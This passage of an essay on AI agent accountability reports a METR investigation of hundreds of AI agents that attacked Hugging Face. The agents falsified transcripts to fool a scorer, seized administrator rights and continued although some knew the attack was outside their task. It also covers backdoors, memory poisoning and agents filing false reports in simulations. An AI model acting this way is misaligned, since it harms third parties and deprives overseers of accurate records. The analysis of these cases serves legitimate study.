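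The investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They identified the agent that started the main message board and the agents responsible for several important steps in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and most or all of the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

They could also trace some delegation. One agent took over notes from the board's founder and handed out hundreds of tasks, which the recipients often divided and passed on. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. But it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, so it would be wrong to treat it as the attack's author.

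Most agents seem to have joined without receiving an assignment. METR used software to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It classified 97 as wanting information about how the test would score them, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but they suggest that tracing the delegated calls backwards would explain only part of the attack.

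For outcomes like this, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the relevant part of the network instead of a single chain, to show whose output influenced whom. That is a sensible way to describe the attack, but it doesn't show how to divide the responsibility.

The degree of responsibility doesn't divide the blame well either. Suppose any one of the 700 agents would have done the same damage alone. Then 699 others would have to change before one agent's participation became decisive, so each would score 1/700. If the attack instead depended on one discovery that no other agent would have made, the agent that made it would score 1. We can't tell from the logs which case is closer to what happened. METR thinks the agents together did some things that a single agent probably could not have done, but it did not run further experiments to test this.

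The result also depends on what the investigator counts as a separate cause. Chockler and Halpern warn that it isn't always obvious which variables to include. Treating each agent as a separate cause could produce hundreds of tiny scores. But about 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so an investigator could instead treat either the model or OpenAI's decision to run the test as a single cause, which might then score 1. These choices are better for accountability because they lead to the deployer, OpenAI, instead of to hundreds of agents.

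Some of the agents' reasoning resembles the excuse, which Thompson rejects, that someone else would have done the same. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, noting "task impossible, peers doing it." METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

### What the investigators could not settle

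Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts but could not tell what the process was or why it stopped the agents, though OpenAI may know.

It was also sometimes unclear which agent had sent a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages during the period METR studied. The investigators found agents that had checked signatures, but they did not find the agent that introduced signing. There was no independent evidence of who held each key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

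Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not the people investigating them. But METR could not rule out more skilful changes. This is a good reason to keep signing and logging outside the agent's control, as Liu and Yu propose.

The messages had a similar problem, because agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the main board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. A signature on the copy would have protected it only from 20 July onwards, after the week when someone might have changed the messages.

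The investigation also depended on delegation. Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large groups of subagents. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it was misleading the investigators. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to rely on the model's judgement for much of the rest.

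The investigation mostly didn't cover questions about people. Before the attack, heavy use by agents caused a system failure on 4 July, and OpenAI then paused several evaluations and worked on a security weakness. It allowed the experiments to restart on 7 July. Thompson would ask who made that decision, what they knew, and whether anyone was responsible for noticing that the agents were communicating. Readers can't answer those questions from METR's report, because METR had agreed with OpenAI not to assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or plans for preventing a repeat.

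This case was easy in one respect, because a single company ran all the agents and held nearly all the records. Hugging Face could direct its complaint to OpenAI without knowing which agent had done what. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 200 companies, each company might have held a few transcripts and had a reason to keep them private. An investigator would then have needed nearly all of those companies to cooperate in order to trace most of the messages to their authors.

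METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR's team could not run the internal OpenAI model that accounted for most of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. This may have been a sensible safety measure, but it prevented the team from changing one message and running the model again to see whether it still joined the attack.

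## Why reputation disciplines professionals but not agents

Suppose an investigator finds that C gave the wrong case size and B used it without checking. If B and C were human purchasing consultants, other clinics might hear about it and hire someone else. *Reputation*, a public record of past conduct that affects whether others will deal with a party, can punish mistakes too small to bring before a court or regulator. Anyone can publish ratings of agents too, but it is much harder to make an agent's rating matter to whoever controls its conduct.

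### Information and sanction

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation as both information and a sanction. On Uber, a low rating warns passengers about a driver, and Uber may remove drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold. Drivers know this, so they have a reason to behave well even with a passenger they will never meet again.

Reputation can provide information without acting as a sanction. A car model's repair record helps buyers predict breakdowns, but the prospect of a bad review can't motivate the car itself to run better.

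A simple condition shows when the sanction works. Cheating, which here includes charging for a check that nobody made, doesn't pay if:

g ≤ p × min(V, k)

Here g is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of being caught, V is the value of a good reputation in future business, and k is the cost of a new identity with an equally good reputation. The formula uses the smaller of V and k because a cheat who is caught can switch to a new identity if it costs less than the lost business.

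Suppose an accountant could save $500 by skipping a check, has a 5% chance of being caught, and has a reputation worth $50,000. The accountant can't change names, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, five times the gain. Suppose an agent's deployer could save the same $500 with the same chance of being caught, but could relaunch the agent under a new name for $10. If customers trust the new name as much as the old one, the expected loss is 0.05 × $10 = 50 cents. A new identity would have to cost at least $500 / 0.05 = $10,000 to deter the deployer.

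The sums in the glove order are smaller, but the result is similar. Suppose C's deployer pays 20 cents for C to check the supplier's listing, and one unchecked answer in a thousand is wrong. Customers can notice the missing check only when the answer is wrong, so p is at most 0.001. If a new name costs $10, the expected loss from skipping the check is at most 1 cent, so the deployer saves money by skipping it. If the deployer had a $50,000 name that it couldn't replace, the expected loss could be as high as $50.

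The condition covers only the incentive that reputation adds. Many accountants would do the check anyway, out of conscience or fear of losing their licence, and a well-trained agent might do it without any threat.

### What cheap names cost everyone else

How much someone loses by changing identity depends partly on how people treat newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) analysed this for the early internet, where creating a new name might take only a few keystrokes.

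In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. This deters deliberate cheating, and almost everyone cooperates. If names are free, a cheater can take the extra 1 and return under a new name with a clean record. Players could prevent this by all refusing to cooperate ever again after a single act of cheating, but then one person pressing the wrong key would end cooperation for everyone.

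A sturdier convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers part of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they are established themselves. Changing names then means paying the dues again, which discourages cheating. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average payoff per round is:

1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average player stays for ten rounds and earns about 0.947 per round, compared with 1 when names are permanent. If a quarter leave, the figure falls to about 0.857. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable convention does significantly better. Some loss is therefore unavoidable when players can change names freely, and honest newcomers bear it on arrival because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

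Friedman and Resnick conclude that positive reputations alone can sustain "quite a lot" of cooperation, though not complete cooperation. Hu and colleagues overstate this finding by citing it as proof that cooperation "collapses" when new names are free.

Real markets already make newcomers bear more of the risk. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. Likewise, agent A could refuse to pay an unfamiliar agent until the gloves arrive and someone has counted them.

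Dues that consist only of time and effort work less well for agents. A human trader who spends two years building a good name loses two years' work by abandoning it. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent could complete many small jobs within hours, then use the resulting record to cheat on one big job. A record of a thousand satisfied customers may therefore be weak evidence of how much the deployer would lose. Dues in money are harder to avoid, because accepting $10 less for a job costs a deployer $10 however fast its agent works.

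Friedman and Resnick also consider charging everyone an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would exclude honest people who can't afford it. They prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person only one permanent pseudonym per market. In their model, these pseudonyms restore almost complete cooperation. Cryptography can keep even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

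Permanent pseudonyms work only if each person has just one. A deployer can make a thousand copies of an agent, so giving each copy a permanent pseudonym would achieve nothing. The pseudonym would have to belong to the person or firm behind the copies.

### Professionals also keep work they should refer

Reputation is a far from perfect check on people. Nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, according to research cited by Hu and colleagues, so the ratings do little to separate good hosts from mediocre ones. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because they feared receiving it in return. When customers don't report bad service, the provider is also less likely to be caught.

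Even accurate ratings may not be enough to make an expert pass work to someone better. *Strategic Referrals Among Experts* (Chen, Jungbauer and Satterthwaite, 2025) models a market with two kinds of specialist and clients who don't know which kind they need. A specialist diagnoses each client, then either treats the problem or refers it. Treatment earns a fee immediately. A referral gives up that fee but makes success more likely, and the public credits the first specialist for the success. A higher success rate then attracts more clients.

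For a specialist who currently refers nobody, it pays to start if:

h × d × s > π

Here h is the percentage growth in demand for each percentage-point improvement in reputation, d is the other specialist's advantage in success rate, and π is treatment's share of the combined fee for diagnosis and treatment. The factor s, which is below 1, discounts the benefit for arriving later. The value of s is higher when the record responds quickly to recent cases and the specialist is patient.

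Suppose diagnosis and treatment together cost $1,000, of which $600 is for treatment. The other specialist would succeed 90% of the time and this one 60%, so d is 0.3. If h is 1.5 and s is 0.8, a referral brings in future business worth 1.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the combined fee, or $360. Referring the client means giving up the $600 treatment fee today, so this specialist keeps the case, even though the client would do better elsewhere and the specialist's reputation suffers.

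If the fees were $700 for diagnosis and $300 for treatment, referring would pay. But Chen and colleagues point out that low treatment fees could discourage people from becoming specialists. They also find that a long record can weaken the incentive to refer, because one more success barely changes the average. AI tools could also weaken this incentive by making professionals better at work outside their speciality. When professionals refer some but not all of the cases that don't suit them, both before and after adopting the tools, the tools reduce referrals and lower the overall success rate.

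This is a theoretical model, and its conclusions depend on how strongly clients respond to reputation. It is consistent with studies Chen and colleagues cite, in which doctors who earned more from treatment referred fewer patients.

Paying for referrals can help, and American lawyers do this by splitting fees. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2004) explains why the payment is hard to set correctly. Suppose an inexperienced lawyer could earn $20,000 by keeping a strong injury case and $3,000 by keeping a weak one. A trial lawyer who can't tell the cases apart offers a flat price for each referral. The price must exceed $20,000 to attract the strong case, but the inexperienced lawyer would then refer the weak one as well.

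Sharing the fee reduces this problem, because a share of a weak case isn't worth much. But it also gives the trial lawyer less reason to work hard. If the trial lawyer keeps two-thirds, an extra hour that adds $300 to the fee earns the lawyer only $200, so the lawyer may spend that hour on something else. In the model, the conflict between these incentives can stop referrals of the most valuable cases, which most need the better lawyer.

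Partnerships that agree in advance on how to share work and income do better, though not always. Garicano and Santos describe how the accounting firm Andersen separated its consulting income from its auditing income in 1988. Auditors who found consulting work could then keep it and earn all the income, or pass it to the consultants, in which case the auditing side received 15%. Auditors started keeping the work, and by 1998 the consultants were seeking arbitration to split the firm.

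*Referrals* leaves reputation with clients out of its model, so it shows only the effect of fees. Together with the work of Chen and colleagues, it suggests that B might keep an unsuitable order even if B's deployer had a reputation to protect. If the deployer is paid only for orders that B completes itself, then whenever another agent could do the job better, the harm from a bad rating has to outweigh the fee the deployer would lose by passing the order on.

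### Why an agent's record is harder to use

Hu and colleagues argue that these problems are far worse with agents. They list eight conditions that reputation needs and four features of language-model agents that undermine those conditions.

A deployer can change an agent's underlying model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name. Several agents running on different models can also share one name. If B's deployer switches to a cheaper model, B keeps the ratings it earned with the better one.

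Agents also have a *switchable persona*. The same model can be cautious or reckless depending on its instructions, and its manner can drift during a long conversation. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

An AI agent's memory can be kept separate from its model. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from a complaint the way a person might. A deployer can store the complaint in an external memory, but can also delete it. An attacker can add false memories, and one method succeeded 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries.

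Finally, *copying an agent takes almost no effort*, so relaunching one is easy. Someone else might also collect enough of a trusted agent's answers to imitate it, then use the imitation for fraud.

The table matches these features to the eight conditions. The glove examples are new.

| What reputation needs | Features that undermine it | In the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that lasts | Replaceable parts, free copying | "B" may run on another model next month |
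| Past conduct that predicts future conduct | Switchable persona, replaceable parts | New instructions make a careful B careless |
| Repeated dealings with the same party | Switchable persona, replaceable parts | The clinic's next order goes to a different version of B |
| Conduct that others can observe | Switchable persona, replaceable parts | B is careful when someone is testing it, but not otherwise |
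| Memory on both sides | Detachable memory, free copying | B's deployer deletes the clinic's complaint |
| Punishment that hurts | Detachable memory, free copying | B loses nothing when its rating falls |
| New identities that are expensive | Replaceable parts, free copying | B's deployer relaunches it for $10 |
| Others who learn from the punishment | Detachable memory, free copying | C never hears what happened to B |

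The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have long disagreed about whom to hold responsible when one of those states commits a crime. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because they don't share a body. The argument about replaceable parts and free copying doesn't depend on this comparison.

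Hu and colleagues also cite a mathematical result about *Sybil attacks*, in which one party creates many false identities that can vouch for one another. No useful reputation system can resist such attacks if it treats all identities alike. This is a serious problem for an open market where anyone can register agents for free. The result does not rule out systems that give more weight to verified identities.

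### Companies have no bodies either

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which lasts, suffers and is hard to duplicate. One objection is that companies have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that people bear the consequences when a company loses its good reputation. Shareholders lose money, employees lose their jobs and executives may face prosecution.

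This answer is correct, but it weakens their argument. It means something that feels nothing can have a reputation, as long as the loss affects people who can change its conduct. B's deployer can respond to bad reviews by making B check case sizes, just as a company's managers can respond by hiring more inspectors.

They accept that holding the deployer accountable works as long as the deployer can be identified. They expect it to fail as chains grow longer and people get blamed for things they can't control, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. They also describe agents that may have no responsible owner, such as those that pay for their own computing and create further agents. Some already operate on blockchains, according to earlier work they cite.

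But the existence of ownerless agents doesn't show that most commerce will depend on them. All three agents in the glove order have deployers, even though the clinic can't see one of them. A clinic could refuse to deal with any agent whose deployer it can't identify, just as it would probably refuse to buy gloves from an anonymous seller.

Another objection is that models are becoming more stable and may eventually learn from experience. Hu and colleagues reply that better training wouldn't stop a deployer from replacing the model, and that an agent that keeps learning would also keep changing, which makes its old record less useful. But people also change as they learn from their mistakes, and their records remain useful because they usually change slowly. Whether agents' records would remain useful depends on how fast the agents change and whether anyone can tell.

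Hu and colleagues also discuss RepuNet, a reputation system that worked in a simulation of agents built on language models. The agents kept their identities and configurations, and nobody tried to manipulate the ratings. The researchers take RepuNet's success as confirmation that reputation works only when the conditions it depends on hold. That is a fair reading, but the result also suggests that the obstacle lies largely in how people deploy and replace agents, which they can change, rather than in language models themselves.

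### Prediction without deterrence

*Dissociative Identity* claims that an agent's record can neither predict its conduct nor deter bad conduct. These claims are easier to assess separately, because keeping the agent on a fixed version could solve much of the prediction problem while doing almost nothing for deterrence.

Hu and colleagues propose *configuration binding*, a cryptographic link between an agent's name and its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change to these would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. If version 3.2 of B had handled 1,000 glove orders under this arrangement and got 980 right, a buyer could reasonably expect it to get about 98% of similar orders right.

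Because agents can be copied freely, a thousand copies of the same version can build up a single record that applies to all of them. By contrast, a patient can learn little about one surgeon from another's results. For routine work, an agent's record might even predict performance better than a person's.

An agent's record predicts its performance only on similar orders under similar conditions. An agent might do well on $50 orders and badly on $50,000 ones. Researchers have also trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appears, and a good record from before the trigger wouldn't reveal the bad behavior. Someone could hijack a reliable agent with hidden instructions in a web page, and its good rating would make the damage worse because more people would trust it.

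Memory causes a further problem. If every new memory counts as a change to B, its reputation resets after each order, so B never builds up a record. If memories don't count, an attacker could plant a false one that changes B's conduct without changing its rating. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how fine-grained the binding should be.

None of this gives version 3.2 a reason to behave well. If its rating falls to two stars, it will handle the next order just as it handled the last. Its deployer could add to its instructions that the rating has fallen and that it must be more careful. That might well improve its conduct, but the improvement would come from the deployer's decision to change the instructions and so create a new version, 3.3.

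A bad rating can still protect buyers, because they can stop using version 3.2, just as drivers avoid an unreliable make of car. The rating removes a bad product from the market after enough people have had trouble with it, but it doesn't improve the product.

Resetting the record after every change could make it easier to escape a bad reputation. B's deployer could change one word of the instructions and offer version 3.3 with no complaints against it. Buyers could protect themselves by distrusting every new version, as Friedman and Resnick would predict. But then an honest deployer that fixed a security fault would lose the benefit of 1,000 completed orders, and might put off the repair.

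Fixing the version doesn't raise k, the cost of a new identity in the deterrence condition. If changing one word costs $10 and buyers trust the new version as much as the old one, the expected penalty for the $500 cheat is still 50 cents. To raise it to $500, the deployer, who decides what each version does, would have to keep something of its own worth at least $10,000 at risk when version 3.2 becomes version 3.3.

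## What could stand in for an agent's reputation

An agent's rating may warn buyers, but it does little to deter the deployer. It also would not recover the clinic's $32,400 from the glove order, and even a human consultant's reputation would not have done that.

Several arrangements could fill part of this gap. Some inform the buyer, some deter the deployer from cheating, and some compensate the buyer afterwards.

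| Substitute | Informs | Deters | Compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's reputation | Yes, about the firm | Yes, if the firm has business to lose | No |
| Public registry of feedback | Only if the feedback is genuine | Barely, while new names are cheap | No |
| Bond | A little | Yes, if it is large enough | Up to the size of the bond |
| Escrow | No | Up to the payment at stake | Returns the price at most |
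| Certification | Yes, about whatever the certifier tested | Only if losing the certificate is expensive | No |
| Insurance | A little, through the premium | Only if the deployer bears part of the loss | Yes, up to the policy's limit |
| Exclusion by other agents | Yes | Only if the deployer can't come back under a new name | No |

### The deployer's good name

The firm that deploys B can replace B's model or relaunch B under another name, but the firm keeps the same customers and owners. If buyers rate the firm, a careless version of B also hurts sales of the firm's other agents. Suppose $200,000 of future profit depends on the firm's name, and the firm could save $500 by skipping a check, with a 5% chance that someone notices and the firm loses that profit. The expected loss is $10,000, twenty times the gain, and relaunching B for $10 doesn't reduce it.

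This works only if buyers know which firm runs an agent, and A2A makes the provider's name optional. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reported that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, has joined a project to build a durable identity layer that would show who is behind an agent. The clinic would then have a name, but it could be the name of a shell company with no other customers.

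The clinic couldn't usefully rate C's deployer, because it would still never deal with it. B's deployer could, since it may buy thousands of such answers a year and is much better placed to notice which suppliers get them wrong, provided that the clinic's complaints give it a reason to look.

A firm's rating is also a poor guide to any one of its agents. If B is one of 50 equally busy agents and fails every order while the others fail none, the firm still has a 98% success rate. A buyer therefore needs the record of the particular version of an agent to predict what it will do, and the firm's record to judge what the firm stands to lose.

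### ERC-8004, a public registry

A public registry could keep records that no deployer can edit. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed one as an extension to A2A. The registry runs on blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, and it launched on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. Its authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, and it doesn't handle payments itself.

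The standard has three parts. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. A reputation registry lets customers leave scores. A validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who repeats the work and loses a deposit if their verdict is wrong. De Rossi and colleagues want security to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

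After the glove order, B could leave C a low score, and C's deployer couldn't delete it. But an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the scores stay with the token, so a firm with a bad reputation could buy an agent with high scores.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how people used the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

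| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once those reviewers are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
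| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Many of the identities are near-copies. On Ethereum, 48% of the agents arrived in batches of up to 182. Across the three chains, 98,702 agents had a usable description, and 77% of them used one of the same 50 texts. Some of this is innocent, because platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them to separate addresses.

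The number of registrations has grown quickly since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 by October 2026. ASPERN, a website that tracks agents' finances, counted 941,317 that month, but could read a description file for only 22% of them. Its count may be higher because it covers more networks.

The flagged reviewers' wallets received their first money from the same source as other reviewers' wallets. Xiong and colleagues call these groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since an exchange or an employer might fund many unrelated people. But on Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept, so most of the others probably never bought anything from the agents they rated.

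Faking a score takes very little money. Suppose C has ten honest ratings that average 80, and buyers want at least 90. If the registry accepted only scores up to 100, C's deployer would need:

10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10 fake ratings of 100

At Base's median price, that costs less than 3 cents. In fact, the registry sets no such maximum, so a single rating of 190 would be enough. A rival can push the average down just as easily. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new wallet.

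In their specification, the standard's designers warn buyers not to trust the plain average and require them to choose which reviewers to count. A clinic, for example, could count only hospitals it knows. This is sensible, but most buyers would need someone to vet reviewers for them, and Xiong and colleagues found that no such service had yet emerged.

Another possible defence is that public ledgers miss most of what agents do. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study of Ethereum data, cautions that Ethereum may not be representative because its high fees push activity elsewhere. However, Xiong and colleagues included networks with lower fees, and the feedback there looks worse. The sums at stake may be too small to show how a mature market would behave, since the median agent on Base in their payment data had received 70 cents.

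Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median score, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half the ratings. They would also limit the influence of each funding source and require evidence of a payment or task. That evidence would offer limited protection, because C's deployer could pay C from another of its own wallets and lose only the fees. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform that also asks for evidence with each rating and gives old ratings less weight. Like ERC-8004, Cairn would mainly inform buyers.

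### Limiting what a fake reputation can steal

Zhang and colleagues accept that people will create fake identities, so they try to limit the damage these can do. In AgentValve, each participant sets how much money it would risk on each agent it trusts. A payment goes through only if one or more paths of such trust from the buyer to the seller can together cover the amount.

Suppose two honest firms each extend $5,000 of trust to a crook, and no other honest party trusts the crook. The crook then invents 10,000 agents that all trust one another with millions. Every chain of trust from an honest buyer to these agents still has to pass through one of the two $5,000 links, so honest buyers can have at most $10,000 in total at risk with them at any time.

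A payment reserves the trust it uses, so two buyers can't rely on the same $5,000 at once. Good or neutral feedback frees the trust, and bad feedback removes it permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and admitting a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

The system needs some trustworthy participants to begin with. A crook could do honest work for months to gain more trust, then steal up to the new limit. AgentValve would cap that loss but wouldn't return the money, and regularly breaking small promises could still be profitable.

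### Bonds and escrow

A *bond* is money that a deployer deposits and forfeits if its agent breaks the agreement. Tomašev and colleagues include one in their framework. A bond works even if the deployer has no reputation, because each new name needs a new deposit. To deter cheating, the bond must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection.

| Purpose of the bond | Calculation | Size |
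|---|---|---|
| Deter a deployer that could save $500, with a 5% chance of detection | $500 / 0.05 | $10,000 |
| Deter C's deployer from saving 20 cents on a lookup, with a 0.1% chance of detection | $0.20 / 0.001 | $200 |
| Compensate the clinic for the gloves | The whole loss | $32,400 |

The size of bond needed to deter cheating depends on the deployer's potential gain, while the size needed for compensation depends on the buyer's potential loss. In the glove order, a $200 bond would give C's deployer enough reason to check the listing but would cover less than 1% of the clinic's loss. Even the $10,000 bond would leave the clinic $22,400 short.

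The calculation also assumes that the agent does one job at a time. If an agent has 100 jobs in progress and a single $10,000 bond, its deployer could gain $50,000 by cheating on all of them and forfeit only $10,000. Each job therefore needs its own $10,000 in reserve, just as AgentValve reserves trust, so 100 jobs require a $1 million deposit. An honest deployer gets the money back, so at 8% interest each $10,000 bond costs it only about $15 a week. But a small firm may be unable to raise $1 million.

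Someone also has to decide when a deployer forfeits its bond. If the money goes to the clinic, the clinic has a reason to complain about good work. If it goes to anyone else, the deterrent is just as strong, but the clinic gets nothing and so may not bother to complain. Where hardly anyone checks the work, no practical bond is big enough. With a 0.1% chance of detection, deterring the $500 cheat would take a $500,000 bond.

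In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant argued against building a single bond design into the standard, because bonds, payments, disputes and ratings protect buyers only in suitable combinations. That seems right, since how long a bond must last depends on the work. A buyer can count a delivery of gloves within a week, so that bond can be short, but a bond for legal advice might have to stay in place for years because mistakes can take that long to appear.

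In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the work passes an agreed check. If the clinic had put $3,600 in escrow and the supplier had accepted payment only from that account, the $36,000 order would have failed for lack of funds. Holding C's fee in escrow would do little, because the fee was only a few cents. Escrow also can't cover losses beyond the price, such as the loss when a clinic cancels an operation because its gloves never came.

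ASPERN counted 29,784 escrows between agents on Cardano, another blockchain, since June 2025. Of these, 164 were still open in October 2026. Agents can evidently use escrow, but the count doesn't show what they were buying or whether anyone settled their disputes fairly.

### Certification and insurance

A certifier tests an agent so that each buyer doesn't have to, much as a licensing body examines doctors. One draft standard on Ethereum's website would combine five kinds of check into a risk score from 0 to 100 and attach it to an agent's ERC-8004 identity. The score concerns security, so an agent could be secure and still misread the size of a case of gloves.

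Like a rating, an agent's certificate means little once the deployer changes the agent, so certifying the deployer's practices would probably work better. For example, a certifier could verify that the deployer's software refuses any order over $1,000 until it has the supplier's own listing. That rule would still apply if the deployer changed the model.

A certificate deters cheating only if the deployer can lose it and losing it costs enough in missed business or in fees for a new one. A certifier that depends on fees from deployers may be slow to withdraw their certificates.

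Insurance is the most direct way to compensate the clinic, but it can weaken deterrence. If B's deployer is fully insured, it can save $500 by skipping a check and leave the insurer to pay for the consequences. The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured firm must pay.

Suppose B's deployer deposits a $10,000 bond and buys insurance for losses above that amount. The bond is just large enough to deter the $500 cheat, and the insurer pays the other $22,400, so the clinic recovers everything even if B's deployer has no other money. If one order in a thousand goes wrong this way, the premium must be at least $22.40 per order, plus the insurer's expenses.

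An insurer would also have its own reason to inspect B, just as the organisations that defend doctors remind them to follow up on referrals. It could charge a higher premium to a firm whose agents cause many claims, so the premium would reflect the deployer's reputation.

An insurer risks large losses if many agents fail at once. If it covers 10,000 orders a year and one in a thousand fails, it expects to pay $224,000. If many of the agents share a model, and a bad update makes one order in ten fail, the insurer owes $22.4 million. An insurer that foresees this will limit its total payout or exclude such failures, so buyers would lose their cover when many of them needed it.

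### Reporting and exclusion by other agents

Agents could also watch one another and expel those that break the rules. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations. Agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. They had rules to follow, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent could report another during the 15 rounds, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing more.

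Half the agents were bad. Ye and Steinhardt had trained some of these on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to the simulations. They told others to win at any cost, sometimes adding a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system.

At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The specially trained bad agents responded by filing false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same bad agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because a rival that overfished reduced everyone's catch.

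Ye and Steinhardt then compared five sets of rules in 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. In the table, a score of 1 means the rules were no better than chance at removing bad agents and sparing good ones.

| Rules | What a report does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | Makes a small language model check the claim first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
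| Backfire | As Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Counts according to the reporter's record, and triggers a check once enough reports add up | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's record more | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire did very well against agents that lied constantly, but it also removed honest agents that made one mistake. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

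RepVote gives a reporter with v confirmed and f rejected reports a reliability of:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A newcomer starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check alone. An agent with four true reports and two false ones also scores 6/9, or 2/3, so it is no worse off than a newcomer despite its lies. EscRepVote replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f). If k is 3, the same agent scores 6/16, or 0.375, and needs another reporter's support to trigger a check.

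This is a reputation system for agents, and it worked because the agents couldn't change their names. In an open market, the agent with 0.375 could return under a new name and start again at 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations for future work. They also measured which agents the system removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better, so their results support exclusion more as protection than as a deterrent.

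Peer reporting also requires witnesses, and in the glove order only B saw C's answer. Witnesses may not report what they saw, as happened during the attack on Hugging Face.

### When the customer cannot judge the work

Buyers of expert services often can't tell whether they got what they needed. A driver whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed a new gearbox. Economists call such services *credence goods*. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) set up markets for such services in which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, played all the experts and customers.

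Each market had four experts and four customers. A customer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the experts knew which. A major treatment cost the expert $6 and solved either problem, while a minor treatment cost $2 and solved only the small one. A solution was worth $10 to the customer, who had to pay even if the treatment failed. A customer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

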